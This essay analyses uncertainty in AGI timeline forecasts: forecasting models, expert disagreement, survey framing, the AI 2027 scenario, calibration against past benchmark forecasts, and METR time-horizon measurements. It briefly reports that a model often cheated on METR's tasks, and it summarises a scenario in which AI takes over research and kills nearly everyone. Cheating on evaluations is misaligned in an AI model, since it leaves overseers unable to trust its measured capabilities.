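The medians in this table span 17 years, but the two Automated Coder rows are the only ones in which different people forecast exactly the same thing. The spread comes from each person's own uncertainty, disagreement between people, and the different thresholds they use.

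### Why one person's range is so wide

A simple model that the AI Futures Project published with its mid-2026 forecasts shows how quickly uncertainty builds up. It starts from how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. If they work twice as fast with AI as without it, the speed-up is 2 and the gain from AI is 1. The model assumes that the gain doubles at regular intervals until the speed-up is so large that a company no longer needs human coders. Kokotajlo's median guesses are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

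Each of those inputs is disputed. In an internal survey, Anthropic's employees estimated that they were sped up by a factor of about 4, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues derive a doubling time of about 3.5 months from such surveys. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound on the speed-up, based on a study by METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

| Speed-up today | Doubling time of the gain | Time until the speed-up reaches 20 |
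|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | 9 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months |

So the same model gives anything from nine months to nearly four years, and this range doesn't include uncertainty about whether the gain will keep doubling at a steady rate or whether 20 is the right target.

The project also extrapolates from AI companies' revenue and from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates for Automated Coder, which made him slightly more confident. The answers are less independent than he says, because the same few people guessed the inputs for all three methods, and each method feeds the same larger model, with the same projections of computing power and research staff. An error in those projections would move all three dates together. The project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously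 biased towards their existing views when they chose the inputs, though they tried not to look at the results first.

Forecasters widen their distributions to allow for such errors. The model Halstead helped build gave Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and used his own judgement to lower the figures to 60% and 80%. This nearly doubled the chance of arrival after January 2035.

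The long right tail comes from an expected slowdown in the growth of spending on AI. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland explains that companies can't keep increasing their spending on chips and researchers at the current rate. If AGI hasn't arrived within a few years, those inputs will grow more slowly and progress will probably slow too. Each later year then brings a smaller advance, so the remaining probability is spread over many years. The AI Futures Project notes that another year of evidence could therefore leave a forecaster less certain of the date, because disappointing progress would shift more of the probability into the years of slow growth, when dates are hardest to predict.

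Lifland also thinks the stages on the way to AGI are correlated. If full automation of coding needs little computing power, the later steps probably need little too. Suppose there are two stages and each takes either one year or five, with equal probability. If the stages are independent, the total is six years in half of cases, and two or ten years in a quarter each. If they always match, the total is two years in half of cases and ten in the other half. A forecaster who adds up separate estimates for each stage and ignores the correlation will report too narrow a range.

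### How much disagreement adds

The clearest evidence of disagreement between forecasters comes from a 2023 debate, *AI Timelines*, because the participants all forecast the same milestone. Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Erdil each estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote in 2023. All three had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. Their median forecasts were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively.

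Ord points out that the three distributions nonetheless overlap a good deal, since each is a stretched version of the same shape, and he thinks mixing them is a reasonable choice for a planner. The table below shows the effect of mixing, using the forecasters' real medians from 2023 but invented widths. Each forecaster's 80% interval runs from the median wait divided by about 3.6 to the median wait multiplied by about 3.6.

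| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 4 years | 1.1 years | 4 years | 14 years |
| Median of 13 years | 3.6 years | 13 years | 47 years |
| Median of 40 years | 11 years | 40 years | 144 years |
| Equal mixture of all three | 2.1 years | 13 years | 76 years |
| 80% weight on the 4-year forecast, 10% on each of the others | 1.3 years | 5.2 years | 30 years |

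The equal mixture has the same median as the middle forecaster but a much wider range, because it adds the disagreement between forecasters to each person's own uncertainty.

Ord's main claim is that everyone should hold a distribution about this broad. Very smart, well-informed people still disagree, so anyone with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that some of her peers see things more clearly than she does. But among true peers, he says, that happens half the time. The forecasters also come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge. Many of them, including Kokotajlo, already have broad distributions.

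A commenter on the essay, who works closely with timelines, accepted much of this but doubted that it should change his forecast much. He gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He wrote that deferring to other experts makes his distribution a bit wider and his median a bit later, but also raises his probability of very early arrival, because some of those experts expect AI even sooner than he does.

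The last row of the table suggests that both could be right. If a forecaster with a median of 4 years gives a fifth of the weight to the two others, her median moves by little more than a year, so she can fairly say that deference hardly matters. But her 90th percentile moves from 14 years to 30, which matters to anyone deciding whether to start a project that takes 15 years.

Ord and the commenter still disagree about how much weight other people's views deserve, and the fact that people disagree doesn't settle that. Ord's "half the time" applies only if the others are peers. The commenter thinks there are good arguments for his own view, but concedes that they aren't clear-cut or easy for others to check, and that there is no consensus. That concession supports Ord's view, as does the 2023 debate, in which the participants each studied for hundreds of hours and still didn't reach agreement.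 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, also finds that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

There are also reasons not to mix forecasts mechanically. If each forecaster has already widened her distribution to allow for the others' views, mixing them counts the same disagreement twice. To avoid this, the commenter usually states probabilities close to those he held before deferring to anyone. The disagreement may also be less lasting than it looks, since Kokotajlo's dates have moved later since 2023 and Erdil's have moved earlier. A narrower range than Ord's is therefore defensible for someone with real expertise, but not for a ministry that has to rely on experts and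 has no good way to tell which of them is right.

### Definitions, wording and conditions

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast for high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047. Their median forecast for full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues note that these medians are 69 years apart. That is a large gap for two milestones that sound close, since occupations are made up of tasks. Respondents may have thought of hurdles to replacing whole occupations that they hadn't considered for tasks. But the size of the gap also suggests that many of them didn't base both answers on a single settled view.

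Sarma and colleagues add that changing how a question is framed can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. For example, a survey might ask for the year by which the chance reaches 50%, or for the chance by a given year. Someone with a clear distribution in mind would give consistent answers to both, so these shifts are a reason for caution about treating a survey median as a measurement. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain some of the disagreement over AGI, but that a substantial part would remain if everyone used the same definition, as the debate of 2023 also shows.

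A condition attached to a forecast can matter as much as the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and experienced forecasters, reports a median of 2050 for AGI from its expert panel in 2026, but this assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The condition excludes futures in which AGI arrives later or never, which makes the median earlier. If the chance of arrival before 2100 were 80%, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be half that, or 40%, and the unconditional median would be later than 2050. It would be the year by which the conditional distribution reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%.

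The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts on a different condition, that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Before mid-2026 this was unclear, because the project's supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. The new condition suits a government that wants to know how much time it has if it does nothing. A forecast of the actual date also has to account for a possible slowdown. If there is a 25% chance of one that would delay Automated Coder past January 2030, Halstead's 60% probability of reaching the milestone by then falls to 45%.

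When people give AI timelines in conversation, they usually leave out how they define AGI, what condition the forecast depends on, and which kind of average they are using. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (2026) discusses the choice of average. Its author at first assumed that people were giving the mean arrival time, but realised that the mean has no finite value if there is any chance that AGI never arrives. People might instead be giving the mean over only those futures in which AGI does arrive. The author guesses that most people give the median, as the best-known surveys and forecasting sites do. One commenter replied that he usually thinks of the mode, and noted that this makes his timelines sound shorter.

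In early 2026, Kokotajlo could have described his timeline as two years, using the mode of his distribution, or four years, using the median. The mean would be later still because the distribution has a long tail.

### A year in a title

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people at everything. It has two endings, and in one of them the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. Many took the title as a prediction, but none of the main authors gave AGI a better than even chance of arriving by the end of 2027. At publication, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

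Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began the first draft of *AI 2027* in early 2024, and it moved to 2028 shortly before publication. The writer Scott Alexander, who helped with the text, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would be annoying. Lifland has since confirmed that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. Alexander suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one in which AI arrives sooner than in about 80% of possible futures.

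When plans can slip, the most likely year is often also an unusually early one. Suppose a project has seven steps, each with a 10% chance of causing a year's delay. The most likely result, with a probability of 48%, is that it finishes on time. But there is a 52% chance of at least one delay, so the median finish is a year late. A story in which each step goes roughly as expected will tend to leave out the delays, because no particular delay is likely.

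Such a story leaves out other surprises too. In AXRP, Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always writes down the most likely outcome will never include it, but it has a 63% chance of happening at least once in 33 months, roughly the period from publication to the end of 2027. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more such events, but that critics would then have called each one far-fetched. The specific details are unlikely in any case. He recalls giving only about a 10% or 20% chance to the AI's goals in the scenario.

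Kokotajlo's note launching *AI 2027* called the team "highly uncertain". The first footnote on the website explained that the team's medians were somewhat later and that the story showed something like its mode, but people who see only the title will miss this. Lifland says the team wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

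When the AI 2027 project published new forecasts at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that the team had postponed its prediction. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland objected that the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that the team was confident about 2027. Other reports, including one in the *Washington Post*, compared the old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario was published and December 2030 in January 2026, so comparing the later median with the scenario's 2027 overstates the change in his view by a year. Some articles also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's inputs. The team wrote to each publication, and the only one that replied denied any error. Lifland accepts some of the blame, since the project hadn't reported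 its earlier medians or its new mode very prominently.

Readers of Ord's essay argued over whether 2027 was a fair choice of year. One said it felt disingenuous to pick the mode when the authors' medians were 2028 and 2031, and feared that the public would dismiss the subject once 2027 had passed. One of the scenario's authors replied that using the mode is fine as long as it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. Another commenter thought it could be more prudent to warn people of a serious risk that might come much sooner than they expect, even if the chance of that is below 50%.

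That last defence relies on a loss function, as did the earlier invented example in which 2030 was the best forecast even though the median was 2035. Weighing the errors this way is a good reason to prepare for an early date, but readers who don't know that an author has done so will take the date for her best guess. Choosing the mode is easier to defend, because a story has to happen at a particular time and a detailed one gives critics something definite to dispute. Neither defence required putting the year in the title, where readers were bound to take it as a forecast. Ord, like the worried reader, expects people to treat the passing of 2027 as a refutation.

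Ord was asked how to explain timelines to people who don't think in distributions. He suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This is almost as brief as naming a single year, but it gives the listener two points on the distribution.

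## Have AI forecasters stated enough uncertainty?

A range of dates helps a planner only if it is about the right width. Nobody can check a forecast of AGI's date until people agree that AGI has arrived. But forecasters have also predicted test scores, company revenues and other quantities that are now known, and those results give some idea of how far to trust their ranges.

### How to score a distribution

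A common way to grade a distribution is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. Suppose a question has four equally wide bins, such as a test score of 0–25%, 25–50% and so on. Someone who knows nothing gives each bin 25% and always scores ln 0.25, or −1.39. A bolder forecaster puts 70% on one bin and 10% on each of the others. She scores −0.36 if her favoured bin occurs and −2.30 if it doesn't. If the favoured bin occurs with frequency *q*, her average score equals that of the uniform forecast when

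−0.36*q* − 2.30 × (1 − *q*) = −1.39

This gives a *q* of about 47%. A forecaster who says 70% and is right only half the time is badly overconfident, but she still does slightly better than someone who knows nothing. The margin for error shrinks as the forecast gets narrower:

| Probability on the favoured bin | On each other bin | Score if right | Score if wrong | How often she must be right to beat the uniform forecast |
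|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | −0.92 | −1.61 | 32% |
| 70% | 10% | −0.36 | −2.30 | 47% |
| 97% | 1% | −0.03 | −4.61 | 70% |
| 99.7% | 0.1% | −0.00 | −6.91 | 80% |

If a forecaster raises her probability from 70% to 97%, her logarithmic score rises by only 0.33 when she is right and falls by 2.30 when she is wrong. If she gives a bin no probability and the outcome falls in it, her score is minus infinity.

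A forecaster can't improve her expected score by exaggerating. If she believes 50% and shares the rest equally among the other bins, she expects to score −1.33 by reporting 70% and −1.24 by honestly reporting 50%. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. However, the logarithmic score ignores near misses. When the third bin occurs, a forecaster who put 70% on the second bin scores the same as one who put 70% on the first.

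### The surprise of 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. They gave full probability distributions and competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each question.

Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) compares the first year's forecasts with the results. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%, a gain more than seven times as large as they expected. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the result was 68%. Both results were in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was somewhat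 faster than they predicted on a video test and somewhat slower on recognising deliberately altered images, but they had given both of these results a reasonable probability.

The central forecasts for MATH and MMLU were too low, and the distributions were too narrow to allow for the error. If 90% intervals are correct and four results are independent, there is about a 5% chance that two or more fall outside them. On its own, this is modest evidence of overconfidence, especially since one advance in AI can raise several test scores at once.

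The platform caused part of the problem, because it limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result without this limit. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record that used software without such a limit. AI's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

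The 50.3% result, up from a previous best of about 7%, was published on the day the forecasts came due. If they had come due a day earlier, the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic. When progress comes in jumps, a forecast distribution should have two peaks, one near the current score and one far above it. Lifland said he would probably have given more weight to high scores if he had been able to combine several components in this way. One commenter pointed to an earlier jump on a language test called Lambada, where the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

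Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, and did much better. According to his *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He points out that this is a sample of two. The Hypermind forecasters again missed badly on MMLU, but beat him on MATH, where their distribution was narrower and still included the result.

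Steinhardt's forecasts for 2024 had wider ranges than those of a group of AI experts but were otherwise similar. The experts' median for MATH was 80% and his was 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%. In 2023, forecasters on Metaculus, who had another year of evidence, gave a 15% chance that the result would exceed the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance that it would exceed his. A well-placed 95th percentile should have a 5% chance of being exceeded. Steinhardt attributed the difference to practice, since most beginners underestimate how wide such an interval has to be.

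### Forecasts that have come due since

The experts in that comparison took part in a 2022 tournament of 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
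|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Adding logarithmic scores is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and the product of the experts' four probabilities is about 65 times the superforecasters' product. This exaggerates the experts' advantage, because all four outcomes reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, and the sum counts that surprise four times. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered climate and weapons. They did not underestimate every technology, since their median forecasts for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 were 32 and 60 times too high.

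Individual forecasters in the tournament were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the rule either. When experts expect a sharp break from a trend, a planner can reasonably ask for their reasons.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, so the median forecasts were clearly too low. But the medians don't show whether individual experts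 had allowed for such a result, and a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

A reader added that this version of the test has only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve five or more out of 15 about 16% of the time, so luck may account for some of the jump. The whole jump still counts toward the forecast, because the forecast is about the highest score reached.

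In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two, with seven months of the year left.

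Forecasters who expected fast progress have done better at predicting AI test scores. The Epoch AI review *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 forecasters. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
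| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These medians were close on two of the tests, too low on two and too high on one. The one large miss was on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But the error in the growth rate mattered more. Many of those who explained their forecasts expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

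Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the total variation in forecasts from the Institute's standing panel came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half from differences between experts. Combining everyone's distributions would therefore roughly double the variance of a typical expert's forecast and make its standard deviation about 40% larger.

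### How AI 2027 did in its first year

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the pace it predicted. Weighting each category equally gives 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project prefers the lower figures because 7 of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which it considers less informative than direct signs of capability.

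The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The story predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The largest doubt concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. The authors now believe the speed-up in early 2025 was lower than they thought when they published the story. They put the figure for late 2025 about where they had originally placed early 2025. The AI Futures Project pointed out in a reply to a reader that there was progress during the year, but that the story's grade is also lower because its starting estimate was too high.

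These grades test the speed of a single story, so they can't show whether the authors' distributions were wide enough. One of its writers described the story as faster than about 80% of possible futures, so events should usually happen later than it predicted. A pace of 65% is roughly what the authors' medians implied, so it doesn't refute their forecasts or do much to confirm them.

### Measurements that carry their own uncertainty

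Much of the argument about timelines now rests on METR's time horizons, which are themselves estimates. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and runs an AI system on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time a person needs. The time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in late 2025, METR put the 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The upper end is nearly five times the lower. For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, METR (2026) published three answers, because the model often cheated on the tasks:

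| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The top of the widest interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and the remaining data barely constrain the point at which the curve falls to 50%. The standard interval also doesn't account for the choice of how to treat cheating. Its upper limit is 40 hours, and both alternative estimates are well above that.

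Claude Mythos Preview is also too capable for METR's tasks. METR gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for the model's 50% horizon, and it warned in August 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR needs longer tasks to measure a system that completes most of the long ones it has now.

Traders on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) forecast the longest 50% horizon of any model released by the end of August 2026. In September 2025 they gave 30% to the top two of six bins, which together covered 16 hours and up. By December they had lowered this to 15%. If METR's lower bound for Mythos settles the question, the result will fall in those two bins, and the December forecast will have been worse than September's despite three months of extra evidence. Spreading the probability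 evenly over the six bins, which would have given those two 33%, would then have beaten both forecasts.

### When the choice of curve matters more than the interval

To turn a horizon into a date, a forecaster needs to know how fast horizons grow. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the full series since 2019. A 16-hour horizon has to double about 3.4 times to reach 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work at about 2,000 hours a year.

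| Doubling time | From 16 hours to a work month | From 16 hours to a work year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 196 days | 22 months | 45 months |

Both rates fit their own data, so choosing between them depends on whether progress really changed pace around 2024 and whether the faster pace will last. *Time Horizon 1.1* also shows how much the measured rate depends on the tasks used. On METR's earlier set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two sets measure slightly different trends.

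*METR Time Horizons* (2026) argues that the fast trend will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been rapidly raising the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, and that share can't keep rising once it is large. A forecaster who accepts this argument should expect growth between the two rates and be uncertain about when the slowdown will start.

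Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2023 debate, faced the same choice in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and that she raised her median to 24 because growth might have sped up. Doubling every 89 days for a year would have turned five hours into about 86, so her median was still much closer to the long-run trend. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that her median already looked clearly too low by early March. Traders had similar expectations to hers. On February 1, Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* gave a 53% chance of more than 20 hours and only a 5% chance of more than 50.

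One of the expert panel's answers also looks odd given both trends. The median expert gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. If the horizon doubled every 196 days, the slower rate, which METR estimated for 50% horizons, it would grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to eight hours in about August 2027. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown or doubted that METR could keep measuring.

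The model behind *AI 2027* had a similar weakness. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when AI would become a superhuman coder, partly by extrapolating the growth of time horizons. In some of the model's runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. One of his main complaints was that this assumption nearly determined the forecast, regardless of the data on current systems.

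The arithmetic supports his claim. If the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an infinite number of doublings takes only 5 / 0.1 = 50 months. The table shows how this affects forecasts of a one-year horizon.

| Horizon today | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 55 months | 34 months |
| 1 minute | 84 months | 42 months |

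Starting with a system sixty times less capable adds nearly two and a half years in the first case and about seven months in the second. Drawing many values for the starting horizon would make the range of dates look well tested, although the date depends mostly on the shape of the curve. Titotal also argued that the past data gave little support for that shape, and that a graph the team had shared didn't show what its model produced.

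Lifland accepted some of the criticisms but defended the idea that each doubling takes less time than the last. He argued that an AI that can do a one-year project may need few new skills to do a two-year project, while moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks may require more. This is plausible, and such a growth curve can be right even if past data can't confirm it. But it is a judgement about how skills work, so a forecaster who isn't sure of it needs to give real weight to the slower curves. The team replaced the model in December 2025. The AI Futures Project also accepts that the graph contained an error, which affects the forecast's grade. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central fast path, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph.

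### Did the medians move too much?

Forecasters revise their estimates long before AGI arrives, and we can use these revisions to partly test whether they stated enough uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 25% chance. Her probability must eventually become 0 or 100%. If she is calibrated and responds sensibly to evidence, the squares of her changes along the way will add up, on average, to 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. A forecaster whose squared changes add up to much more is overreacting to news or was too confident to begin with.

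In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a 2025 post from the safety organisation Redwood Research, the writer lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. The square of that change is 0.01, about a twentieth of the total squared change expected for a forecast that starts at 25%, so it isn't evidence of overreaction. He moved the other way in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), after several models in a row beat his expectations.

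Medians for several milestones have moved by much more than ten percentage points might suggest:

| Who | Milestone | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 (April 2025) | December 2030 (January 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | late 2029 (around the end of 2025) | mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | early 2032 (around the end of 2025) | mid-2030 (April 2026) |
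| AI researchers in surveys | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) |
| AI researchers in surveys | Full automation of labour | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) |

Lifland's dates come from AI Productivity (2026), a website about AI tools, and the AI Futures Project confirms that his median moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's. The moves of one to three years are small compared with Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AI that matches top experts, which spans more than 20 years. The forecasts moved to later dates in 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's most recent update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters moved their dates slightly earlier and became somewhat more confident.

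Kokotajlo's revised forecast in early 2026 also shows where his uncertainty lies. The AI Futures Project reports that he cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles steadily from 1.5 hours, it reaches the required length in 66 months with the old figures and 42 with the new ones. The lower requirement alone would account for 9 months of that 24-month difference. His full model lets growth speed up and gives earlier dates. But he lowered the requirement because of a judgement about what the job requires, which more precise measurements of the trend wouldn't have settled.

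The long-run shift among wider groups is harder to reconcile with their earlier forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that the time to AGI implied by Metaculus forecasts had fallen from 50 years to five by 2025, even for definitions that include robotics. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had a median 50 years away and an 80% interval from 14 to 180 years. If her median in 2025 was five years away, it had moved to 2030, a date by which she had originally given AGI only about a 5% chance of arriving. A calibrated forecaster should rarely need to revise her forecast so much.

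The direction of the revisions matters too, because a median should move later as time passes without the milestone. In the invented distribution at the start, the median was 2035. If 2030 passes without the milestone, the quarter of the probability up to that year is ruled out, and the median of the rest is 2040. Forecasts on Metaculus and in the surveys moved earlier despite this effect. Either the new evidence was very surprising or the old medians were too late, and the repeated underestimates of test scores make the second explanation more likely. But the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models probably caused both the revisions and the missed test scores, so they aren't independent evidence that forecasters will keep underestimating progress.

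### Does accuracy on short questions carry over to AGI?

The 2022 tournament partly tested whether accuracy on short-term questions could help people decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so their track records don't favour either the more worried or the less worried forecasters.

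There are good reasons to expect only a weak link between accuracy in forecasting test scores and accuracy in forecasting AGI. A forecaster can predict next year's test score from a trend and a few facts about planned models, but forecasting AGI also requires deciding what AGI requires and how well tests measure it. Epoch AI notes in its review that even RE-Bench, which METR designed to resemble AI research, uses clean tasks with quick feedback, unlike work on a real project with millions of lines of code. Two people could therefore predict every score correctly and still disagree by decades about when AI will replace researchers.

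Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration on AGI itself. Still, if experts can be five years off in forecasting a programming test, a narrow interval for AGI needs strong justification, although we can't tell from past errors how much wider it should be.

The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%. Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that AI matching top experts will arrive by the same year.

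## How can a plan be chosen when the probabilities are not trusted?

Suppose a ministry in the four-plan example was given those three estimates of the chance of early arrival, 1%, 9% and 50%. It should choose Middle at 1% or 9%, while at 50% Fast and Mixed would be about equally good. If it can't tell which forecaster to believe, it may prefer a method of choosing that doesn't need the probability.

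### Rules that use only the payoffs

Under the worst-case rule, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, the planner finds the lowest payoff each plan could give and chooses the plan whose lowest payoff is highest. Under minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed, the planner chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A plan's regret in a given outcome is the gap between its payoff and the payoff of the best plan for that outcome. If AI arrives late, for instance, the best plan is Slow, which yields 12 points. Mixed yields 7, so its regret is 5.

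| Plan | Lowest payoff | Regret if early | Regret if middle | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Middle | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Slow | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed | **6** | 4 | 3 | 5 | **5** |

Under both rules the ministry chooses Mixed, which also has the highest expected value at the ministry's original probabilities. This agreement is partly luck, because neither rule takes account of probabilities. If the chance of early arrival were only 1%, with the rest divided between middle and late arrival in the same ratio as before, the expected value of Middle would be 8.05 and that of Mixed 6.99. The ministry would still choose Mixed under both rules, giving up 1.06 points, or about 13% of Middle's expected value.

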